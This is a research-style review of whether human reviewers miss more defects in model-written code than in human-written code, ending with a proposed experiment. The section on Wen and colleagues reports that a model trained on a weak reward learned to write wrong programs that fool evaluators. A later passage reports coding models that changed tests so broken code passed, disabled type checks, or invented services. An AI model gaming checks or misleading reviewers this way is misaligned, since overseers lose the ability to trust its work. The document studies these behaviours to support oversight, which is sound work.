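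The expression `items[-n:]`, which wrongly returns the whole list when `n` is zero, looks the same whether a person or a model writes it. It can be harder to see in model-written code only because of the surrounding code or the reviewer's expectations. A model's defects can also be harder to see on average, even if each type is equally visible in human-written code, because a model that makes no syntax errors leaves a larger share of missed edge cases. A reviewer with twice as much code to read may miss more defects of every kind, whoever wrote them.

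### How tidy code could mislead a reviewer

The argument that the same defect is harder to see in model-written code has three premises:

1. Reviewers use untidy or odd code to decide where to look closely.
2. In human-written code, these signs tend to accompany defects.
3. Model-written code is tidy whether it is right or wrong.

If all three are true, the signs are not useful in model-written code, and a reviewer who relies on them will look in the wrong places.

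The evidence that reviewers use style to decide how closely to check code is indirect. Hellendoorn, Devanbu and Bacchelli (2015), in *Will they like this?*, measured how closely proposed changes to open-source projects resembled each project's existing code. Rejected changes resembled it less than accepted ones did, and reviewers were more likely to examine the less similar changes thoroughly. Reviewers do notice style, since about a third of code reviews contain feedback on conventions such as naming and formatting, according to *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014). But unfamiliar-looking changes more often come from newcomers, which is another reason for reviewers to check them carefully.

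Reviewers also differ in what they find suspicious. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) describes "code smells", features that suggest trouble without being defects themselves, and notes that people seldom agree on them.

### Defective lines are less predictable

The best-known evidence for the second premise comes from human-written Java. In *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code*, Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues (2015) collected 8,296 defect-fixing commits from ten projects. They treated the lines each fix removed as defective, and used a simple statistical model to measure how predictable every line was from the rest of the project. Like Improta and colleagues, they measured entropy, the uncertainty in bits per token. One extra bit means that the tokens are, on average, half as probable.

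For fixes that removed at most two lines, the defective lines had 1.67 to 1.80 bits more surprisal per token than other lines, so their tokens were about a third as probable. For all fixes of up to 30 lines, the difference was 0.80 to 0.84 bits, perhaps because larger fixes also change lines that are only indirectly related to the defect. On average, the corrected lines were more predictable than the defective ones they replaced.

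In one example, a program created a directory without checking whether this had worked. Such code usually includes the check, so the line had a high entropy of 9.21 bits. Adding the check reduced it to 5.34 bits. In another case, a programmer copied a line containing `maxChunkSize` and forgot to change the name to `maxHeaderSize`. The defective line looked normal because the same text appeared elsewhere, and correcting it raised its entropy by 5.75 bits. The `p1` mistake that GPT-3.5 repeated is of the same kind.

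Defective and sound lines overlap a great deal in predictability. If predictability follows bell curves of equal width in the two groups, a random defective line is less predictable than a random sound one about 65% of the time for the smallest fixes and 57% for all fixes. For a reviewer who reads 5% of the code, starting with the least predictable lines was 17% better than reading in random order. Adjusting the ranking for the type of statement and how often that type had been defective before made it more than twice as good as random order.

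Developers had left almost all the "sound" lines unchanged, so part of the difference may apply to changed lines in general. Human reviewers also judge code by its appearance, not by computed probabilities, so the study supports the second premise only for oddness as a machine measures it. A link between that measure and what reviewers notice is plausible but untested.

### Does untidiness separate wrong model code from right?

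Models tend to write tokens to which they assign high probability, in defective code as well as correct code. Improta and colleagues found that model-written code has a more regular structure than human-written code. Training on human approval might add to this by favouring code that reads well. To test the third premise, researchers need to compare correct and incorrect programs from the same models.

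In the nearest test, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Functional Correctness*) ran static analysis on 65,663 Python programs that 73 models wrote for LiveCodeBench, and compared those that passed the tests with those that failed. Passing programs had somewhat better maintainability scores, but the two groups overlapped strongly in Pylint's warnings, errors and suggestions for restructuring. The comparison is imperfect because some failing programs may be unfinished, and easier problems lead to both cleaner code and more passing programs.

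The paper's averages also allow a comparison that holds model and difficulty constant. The table shows Pylint findings per hundred lines on hard problems, and its column for all programs is calculated from those averages.

| Model | All programs | Passing programs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 26 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44 | 45 |

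For all ten models that the paper reports in detail, the figure for all programs is within about 6% of the figure for passing programs alone. This understates the difference between passing and failing programs, because the passing ones count towards both figures. But if the failing programs were much untidier, the figure for all programs would still be clearly higher, unless nearly every program had passed.

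This supports the third premise in a modified form, since model-written code is not always tidy. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B averaged 127 findings per hundred lines even in programs that passed the hard problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code quality, cites a study that found style or maintainability issues in nearly half of ChatGPT's solutions. The argument requires only that untidiness does not distinguish wrong code from correct code.

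Most of Pylint's findings concern conventions, which are only part of what a reviewer notices. Huang and colleagues also compared whole programs, whereas a reviewer has to decide which lines to examine within a program. They included no human-written programs, so their results do not show that untidiness is a weaker sign of defects in model-written code than in human-written code.

The model's own probabilities may help reveal defects. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues in which generated code was less often correct when the model's entropy was higher. A reviewer cannot see these probabilities in the finished code, although a code editor could display them. They would not help with every defect, since Codex gave known human-written defects about the same probability as their fixes.

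### A calculation with invented numbers

A hypothetical example illustrates how much losing untidiness as a sign of defects could matter. Suppose 100 of 1,000 blocks of human-written code are defective, and 60% of the defective blocks and 20% of the sound ones look untidy.

- The 240 untidy blocks consist of 60 defective and 180 sound ones, so 25% are defective.
- The 760 tidy blocks consist of 40 defective and 720 sound ones, so 5.3% are defective.

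Now suppose that 10% of the blocks in a model's code are also defective, but that tidy and untidy blocks are equally likely to have defects. A tidy block is then almost twice as likely to be defective as a tidy human-written one. A reviewer who reads only the 240 untidy human-written blocks encounters 60 of the 100 defects, but 240 blocks of the model's code chosen by appearance would contain only about 24.

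The loss comes entirely from reviewers looking in the wrong places. The calculation treats a defect as no harder to recognise once the reviewer reads the block, so a reviewer who reads every block with equal care loses nothing. The result also depends on the model's overall defect rate. If only 5.3% of its blocks were defective, a tidy block from the model would be as safe as a tidy block written by a human.

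The invented sign is also stronger than the one Ray and colleagues measured. Given their difference for the smallest fixes, and the same assumption about bell curves, a sign that appears in 20% of sound blocks would appear in about 39% of defective ones. A tidy human-written block would then have a 7.8% chance of being defective. A tidy model-written block would still have a 10% chance, so the increase from human-written to model-written code would be much smaller than in the first calculation.

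### Crude mistakes and familiar patterns

Some model defects may be easier to see because they are crude. Tambon and colleagues point out that human programmers seldom write an if/else with identical branches or call functions that do not exist. The 34 practitioners and researchers in their survey rated how hard each of the ten patterns is to diagnose, from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). The averages below come from the published answers.

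| Pattern | Average difficulty | Share who chose 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax Error | 1.2 | 0% |
| Hallucinated Object | 1.3 | 3% |
| Incomplete Generation | 1.5 | 9% |
| Silly Mistake | 1.6 | 0% |
| Prompt-biased Code | 1.8 | 6% |
| Wrong Attribute | 2.3 | 9% |
| Wrong Input Type | 2.3 | 21% |
| Misinterpretation | 2.5 | 21% |
| Non-Prompted Consideration | 2.6 | 26% |
| Missing Corner Case | 3.4 | 53% |

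Tambon and colleagues conclude that most defect patterns are easy to diagnose, except for misread specifications, unrequested behaviour and missed edge cases. Only missed edge cases scored above the middle of the difficulty scale.

The survey's example of a missed edge case is a function that checks whether a network address belongs to the local computer. Codex's version accepts `localhost` and two standard numeric addresses but not the computer's own network name. Nothing in the code looks wrong, so a reviewer has to think of the missing name to notice the defect. One respondent admitted they might well forget one of the numeric forms themselves.

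Most defect patterns are easy to diagnose, but the three that are not made up 44% of the labels in the researchers' sample. They accounted for 35% of the labels for CodeGen and 50% of those for Codex, the stronger model. Defects may therefore become harder to see on average as models improve, even if each kind stays equally visible. Compilers, type checkers and test runs also remove many of the easy defects before a person reads the code.

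The ratings probably understate how hard the defects are to find, because respondents saw a description and a faulty example of each pattern and so already knew what was wrong. Respondents did not rate the same defects in human-written code, so the survey cannot show whether defects are easier to see in model-written or human-written code.

The shorter functions that Improta and colleagues found could also help reviewers because there is less to read, unless a function is short because it omits a necessary check. Shorter code is not always simpler. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a comparison that found model-written code "shorter yet more complicated" than reference solutions. It also cites a study in which projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor had a lasting increase in code complexity.

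Reviewers may also learn to recognise a model's habits. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from developer discussions on Reddit and Hacker News. Some developers said they recognised generated code by emojis in the comments or a comment on every step. These signs help reviewers identify generated code but do not reveal defects in it.

Other habits in the posts are closer to defects. Developers described models that added a delay with `setTimeout` instead of fixing the underlying problem, switched off type checking for a value to silence an error, or changed tests so that broken code passed. A reviewer who knows these habits could look for them instead of the signs that help find defects in human-written code.

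Some defects would still look convincing. In one post, an agent invented external services and wrote stand-ins for them, so the code fitted together although the services did not exist. These posts are anecdotes, and complaints are probably over-represented because the researchers found the discussions by searching for "AI slop".

### Less time and no author to ask

Reviewers can miss more defects because they have more code to read. One post that Baltes and colleagues quote describes a team of six reviewers that received 30 pull requests a day, or five each if one person reviews each request. Another mentions pull requests of 1,000 to 2,000 lines that appeared to be almost entirely generated. Human-written changes of the same size and number would create the same problem, but using a model makes it much quicker to produce that much code.

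A reviewer of a model's code may also have nobody to ask what the code is meant to do. If a programmer had written the function that sorts a parser's flags, the reviewer could ask whether the sorting was deliberate, but someone who submits a model's code may not know. One developer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another described asking colleagues whether they understood the code they had submitted, and rejecting it when they said no.

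The reviewer can question a coding agent instead, but if the agent misread the specification, its explanation may contain the same misreading.

Some developers in these discussions refuse to review pull requests longer than 500 lines. Others ask submitters to review their own code first or explain it in a meeting. These measures give reviewers more time and information for each line, but they do not make tidiness a better sign of correctness. If reviewers still missed more defects in small, well-explained changes by models than in similar changes by humans, workload could not explain the difference.

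## Experiments with human reviewers

Researchers could test whether defects are harder to spot in model-written code by giving people human-written and model-written programs with comparable defects and counting how many defects they find in each. Existing experiments test parts of this by changing how a model is trained, changing the label that tells reviewers who wrote the code, or having people repair code that a model actually wrote.

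### How much reviewers miss in human-written code

People miss many defects when they review other people's code. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers who read code without a set method found about 43% of the defects and those who used a checklist found about 35%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both figures were low compared with some related work, so they are not a general rate, but it might still be normal for reviewers to miss half the defects in a model's code.

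In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review four short programs, three of which contained planted bugs. Some engineers left no comments even on the faulty programs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment.

Other experiments measure the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that reviewers approve. This can differ from the share of defects missed, because a reviewer can reject a wrong program on a vague suspicion without finding the defect, or find only one defect in a program that has four.

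### Training a model to pass a quick check

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to win approval, makes the model's mistakes more convincing.

The researchers trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small open model, to imitate reference solutions to the APPS contest problems, which have an average of 34 tests each. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using an automatic reward because they did not have enough human ratings of programs. Evaluators in a pilot study had typically checked a program with two or three simple tests of their own, so the model received a reward of 1 if its program passed the two simplest APPS tests and 0 otherwise.

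This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as two evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63). True correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49.

Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They rated their confidence that each program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and a rating above 50% counted as approval.

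The false acceptance rate rose from 29.6% before the training to 47.9% after it. The researchers calculated both rates on problems that the model got wrong before and after the training, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increase. Answers of "unsure" counted as rejections, so the share of wrong programs that evaluators failed to recognise was even higher than these rates.

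The evaluators' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points after the training, although the model solved hardly any more problems. Their overall error rate rose by almost the same amount, from 31.3% to 45.7%, so almost all the extra approvals must have been of incorrect programs. If the evaluators had just become more lenient, they would probably have approved more correct programs too, and the error rate would have risen less than the approval rate.

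The reviewers put at least as much effort into the trained model's programs as into the original model's. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each of the trained model's programs, compared with 540 seconds on each of the original's, and wrote slightly more tests for them.

### What the misleading programs looked like

The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one pair, the trained model's program was more convincing because it passed every test the evaluator tried, but it passed only 26.8% of the APPS tests for the problem, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

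The trained model's program was also harder to read. The original model had put the main decision in a separate function called `check`, where the evaluator could easily find the error, while the trained model used nested loops and many conditions. The trained model's wrong programs generally had fewer helper functions and more branches, so evaluators relied more on running tests than on following the logic.

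The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. One problem concerns a cinema clerk who starts with no money and sells 25-ruble tickets to a queue of people, each holding a 25, 50 or 100-ruble note. The program has to decide whether the clerk can give everyone change. For a customer with a 100-ruble note, the original model's program looks at the two previous customers:

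```python
if b[i-1] == 25 and b[i-2] == 25
```

Evaluators easily noticed that the first customer has nobody in front of them. Wen and colleagues write that the line would cause an out-of-range error, but Python would instead count back from the end, as it does with `items[-n:]`, and look at the last two people in the queue. Either way, the line looks suspicious. The trained model's program checked that the earlier position existed before using it. The program was still wrong, but it passed all five of the evaluator's tests.

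These results only partly fit the idea that tidy code misleads reviewers. The trained model's programs lacked a familiar warning sign, but they were less tidy than the original model's. Evaluators apparently accepted these programs because the complicated code led them to use simple tests, which the model had learned to pass.

### The same training with a better reward

Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a reward for true correctness, given only if its program passed all the APPS tests. Evaluators judged programs for 160 of the original 250 problems. The model solved more problems, and the false acceptance rate increased much less than it had under the weaker reward. The evaluators' confidence also matched the programs' correctness better.

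This control is the most informative part of the experiment because it changes the suspected cause and keeps the training method the same. It indicates that the weak reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

No person rated the programs during training, so the programming result is as much about weak tests as about human approval. In a parallel experiment on questions about long texts, the researchers used rewards learned from human judgments, and the false acceptance rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. This makes it more plausible that training on human approval would have a similar effect on code, although the answers in that experiment were prose arguments.

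The size of the effect on programs is uncertain. The sample contained about 100 problems that both versions got wrong, which gives the 18-point increase a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after the training, but a test comparing each evaluator's errors on the two versions was only just significant (p = 0.049). Experienced reviewers, or students with more than ten minutes, might have caught more.

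The experiment also included no human-written programs. It compared two versions of a model, so it shows that training can make a model's defects harder to see, but not that they are harder to see than a person's. It doesn't show where current models fall between the two versions either. A model is closer to the version that misled people if developers train it with a few simple tests, and closer to the control if the tests are thorough.

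### Does a label change how people read?

Reviewers may treat code differently just because they believe a model wrote it. Researchers can isolate this effect by showing all reviewers the same code and changing only the stated author.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) used an eye tracker to record where 32 practitioners from 20 organisations looked while reviewing code. The participants reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before October 2021, and the researchers had added faults to it. Each participant saw some passages labelled as the work of an invented tool, CodeForgeAI.

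Participants looked at labelled passages for longer. On a six-line passage, the label added about 5 seconds, or a third. On a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference on very short passages.

The label did not change how far people's eyes jumped between points on average. Khojah and colleagues measure thoroughness by this distance, because short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming. They conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly, even though many said they had.

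Some or all of the extra time may be due to the prompt shown with the code rather than the label's claim about authorship. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, while the unlabelled version had no prompt. Fourteen participants said they used the prompt in their review, and some repeatedly looked back and forth between it and the code.

Khojah and colleagues did not measure whether participants found the faults. They cite earlier research in which people who looked at faulty code for longer found more bugs, so the extra time could have helped. But that finding is a correlation, and people may also look longer at a passage because they don't understand it.

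The interviews suggest that a label can affect people in opposite ways, which an average across all reviewers could hide. Twelve participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted models expected fewer logic errors and concentrated on style and consistency, while those who distrusted them concentrated on logic. One game developer said they would assume a person had a reason for writing strangely complex code, but would find the same code suspicious if a model had written it.

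### Does a label change what people accept?

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) had 385 participants each review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision to the code. The researchers varied the complexity of the code, whether a label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, and whether the revision was correct.

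Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was more complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, either overall or on how much complexity mattered.

This doesn't rule out a modest effect of the label. With one decision per participant and about 190 people per label, a comparison is likely to detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. Only some participants saw a wrong revision, so the experiment was even less sensitive to changes in false acceptance.

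The result for complexity agrees with what Wen and colleagues observed. But it does not imply that model-written code is generally harder to review, because the models Improta and colleagues tested wrote functions with fewer branches than people did.

In the Microsoft experiment, Butler and colleagues varied whether a commit message disclosed the use of AI and whether the author appeared to be a junior or a principal engineer. Disclosing AI use again had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but reviewers rated the same code higher when the author appeared to be senior.

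Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code, so the result may not apply to people who rarely use it. Some may also have overlooked the disclosure. In the written feedback, 28 of 238 responses mentioned AI when the message disclosed its use, compared with 7 of 236 when it did not. The programs contained eight planted bugs in total, but the study measured ratings and the number of comments, not how many bugs the comments identified.

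Earlier research did find a bias against machines. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 37 students accepted changes less often when the label attributed them to a machine. The effect was small, and the label referred to an automatic repair tool that predated language models. Rahman and colleagues call the overall evidence on labels mixed.

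Reviewers' self-reports suggest a larger effect. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, and 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored change, compared with 19.4% for a human-authored one. These answers may overstate the effect, since Khojah's participants believed they read labelled code more thoroughly than their eye movements indicated.

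Records of actual reviews show a smaller difference. According to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers exchange 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers may be more careful with AI-generated code, or the code may need more correction.

### Repairing code that Copilot wrote

For *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had Copilot write parts of three Java programs, choosing prompts that led it to make particular kinds of mistakes. Twenty-eight participants from a university community then had 20 minutes per program to check and repair the code. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written it and told the other half nothing about its origin.

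The informed group repaired 57.7% of the 12 defects on average and the uninformed group 44.6% (p = 0.042). The informed group did better on eight defects, equally well on three and worse on one. Knowing the code's origin seems to have helped, although the informed participants also used Copilot more and reported a heavier mental workload. Their advantage may have come from more careful reading, more help from Copilot, or both.

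A repair rate also differs from a detection rate. Someone can notice a defect but fail to correct it in time, and 12 of the 28 participants had only just finished an introductory Java course.

Some of the defects were crude. In a program for managing a zoo, Copilot's code for creating a lion set the colour of its feathers instead of its fur. In another program, Copilot copied the sample answer into a series of conditions instead of computing a result. Participants called such errors ridiculous or confusing, and several said that people would not make them.

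Even so, 11 of the 14 uninformed participants said they had not realised that a model wrote the code. Unusual mistakes did not make them suspect a model, and many participants praised the code's style, variable names and comments. The participants were mostly students looking at Copilot output from 2024 or earlier, and developers who work with coding agents every day may be better at recognising generated code.

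Tang and colleagues did not include human-written code. Participants compared Copilot's mistakes with human ones from memory, so the study cannot show which kind is easier to find.

### What each experiment can say

| Study | What the researchers varied | What they measured | What it can say about model defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The training of one model | Approval of wrong programs | A weak reward can make them harder to see |
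| Khojah and colleagues | The label on human-written code | Eye movements | A label with a prompt changes reading time |
| Singh and colleagues | The label and the code's complexity | Acceptance of correct and wrong revisions | Complexity raises false acceptance, and any label effect is probably not large |
| Butler and colleagues | Disclosure of AI use and the author's seniority | Ratings and number of comments | Disclosure need not change opinions of the code |
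| Tang and colleagues | Whether people knew that Copilot wrote the code | Successful repairs | Knowing the origin may help people fix them |

None of the five experiments both varied who actually wrote the code and scored the defects that reviewers found. Combining their results does not show the effect of authorship either. The Copilot repair rate of 44.6% is close to the 43% of defects that reviewers found in 2009, but the programs, defects, participants and tasks were all different.

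*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still lists as future work controlled studies of how AI-authored pull requests affect reviewers' thinking, including whether reviewers rely too much on automation or become tired.

### A decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would start with code that professional programmers and current models had written to the same specifications. The researchers would first run the compiler, the type checker and ordinary tests on all the code, and keep only the defects that these missed, because reviewers seldom see the others.

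They would then build two sets of program pairs, because model-written defects could be harder to see for different reasons.

- In the first set, both programs contain the same defect. The researchers take a correct human-written function and a correct model-written function for the same task, and put the same mistake into each, such as `items[-n:]` without a check for zero. Any difference in detection must then come from the surrounding code.
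- In the second set, each program contains a defect that its author really made. The researchers match the pairs by type, such as a missed edge case, a misread requirement or a missing authorisation check, and as far as possible by length. This set shows whether models make less visible mistakes of the same type.

The researchers could weight each defect type's detection rate by how often people and models each produce it, to test whether the models' mix of types is also harder for reviewers to spot.

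Half of the model-written programs and half of the human-written ones would be labelled with the wrong author. If reviewers missed more defects in model-written code under both labels, the cause would be the code itself, but if the result depended on the label, the cause would be their expectations. At the end, the researchers should ask reviewers to guess who really wrote each program, to check whether they believed the labels, and would then have to explain the deception.

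To count as detecting a defect, a reviewer would have to mark the faulty place and describe an input or situation in which the program fails, not just reject the program. Judges who did not know the author would check the answer. Reviewers would also need to see correct programs. If a label made them reject 10 percentage points more of both the wrong and the correct programs, their false acceptance rate would fall, but they might be no better at telling the two apart.

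The time limit should be about as long as professional reviewers normally spend on a change of the same size, which the researchers could measure. Reviewers should also be able to run the code, as they could in Wen and colleagues' experiment. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), an experiment with 29 professional developers, recorded the issues they identified, the time they spent and their confidence, and all three measures would be useful here.

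### How many reviews it would take

Suppose reviewers find 50% of defects in human-written programs and 40% in comparable model-written ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of reviews of defective programs needed for each kind of author is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6] / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

or 770 in total. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The formula treats the reviews as independent.

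If each person reviews four defective programs written by people and four written by models, the experiment needs 97 reviewers. Differences in skill between reviewers largely cancel, because everyone reviews both kinds. If each person also reviews eight correct programs and spends ten minutes on every program, the work would take 2 hours and 40 minutes per person and about 260 hours in total. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours for their two tasks, so 260 hours is not prohibitive.

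More specific questions require larger samples. Detecting the same 10-point difference separately for each of six defect types would require 4,620 reviews of defective programs, or 578 people. Detecting whether a label changes the gap between human and model code by 10 points would require about four times the original number of people, or roughly 385.

The number of different defects matters as much as the number of reviewers. By chance, some pairs will have a more visible defect in the human version and others in the model version. If the true gap varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, an experiment with 50 pairs needs about 1,190 reviews instead of 770. With fewer than 18 pairs, no number of reviewers would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, because the result would depend too heavily on which defects the researchers had chosen. Tang and colleagues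 used 12 defects and Butler and colleagues eight, so under this assumption, adding a human-written or model-written counterpart to each would still leave too few pairs to reach that chance, even with thousands of participants.
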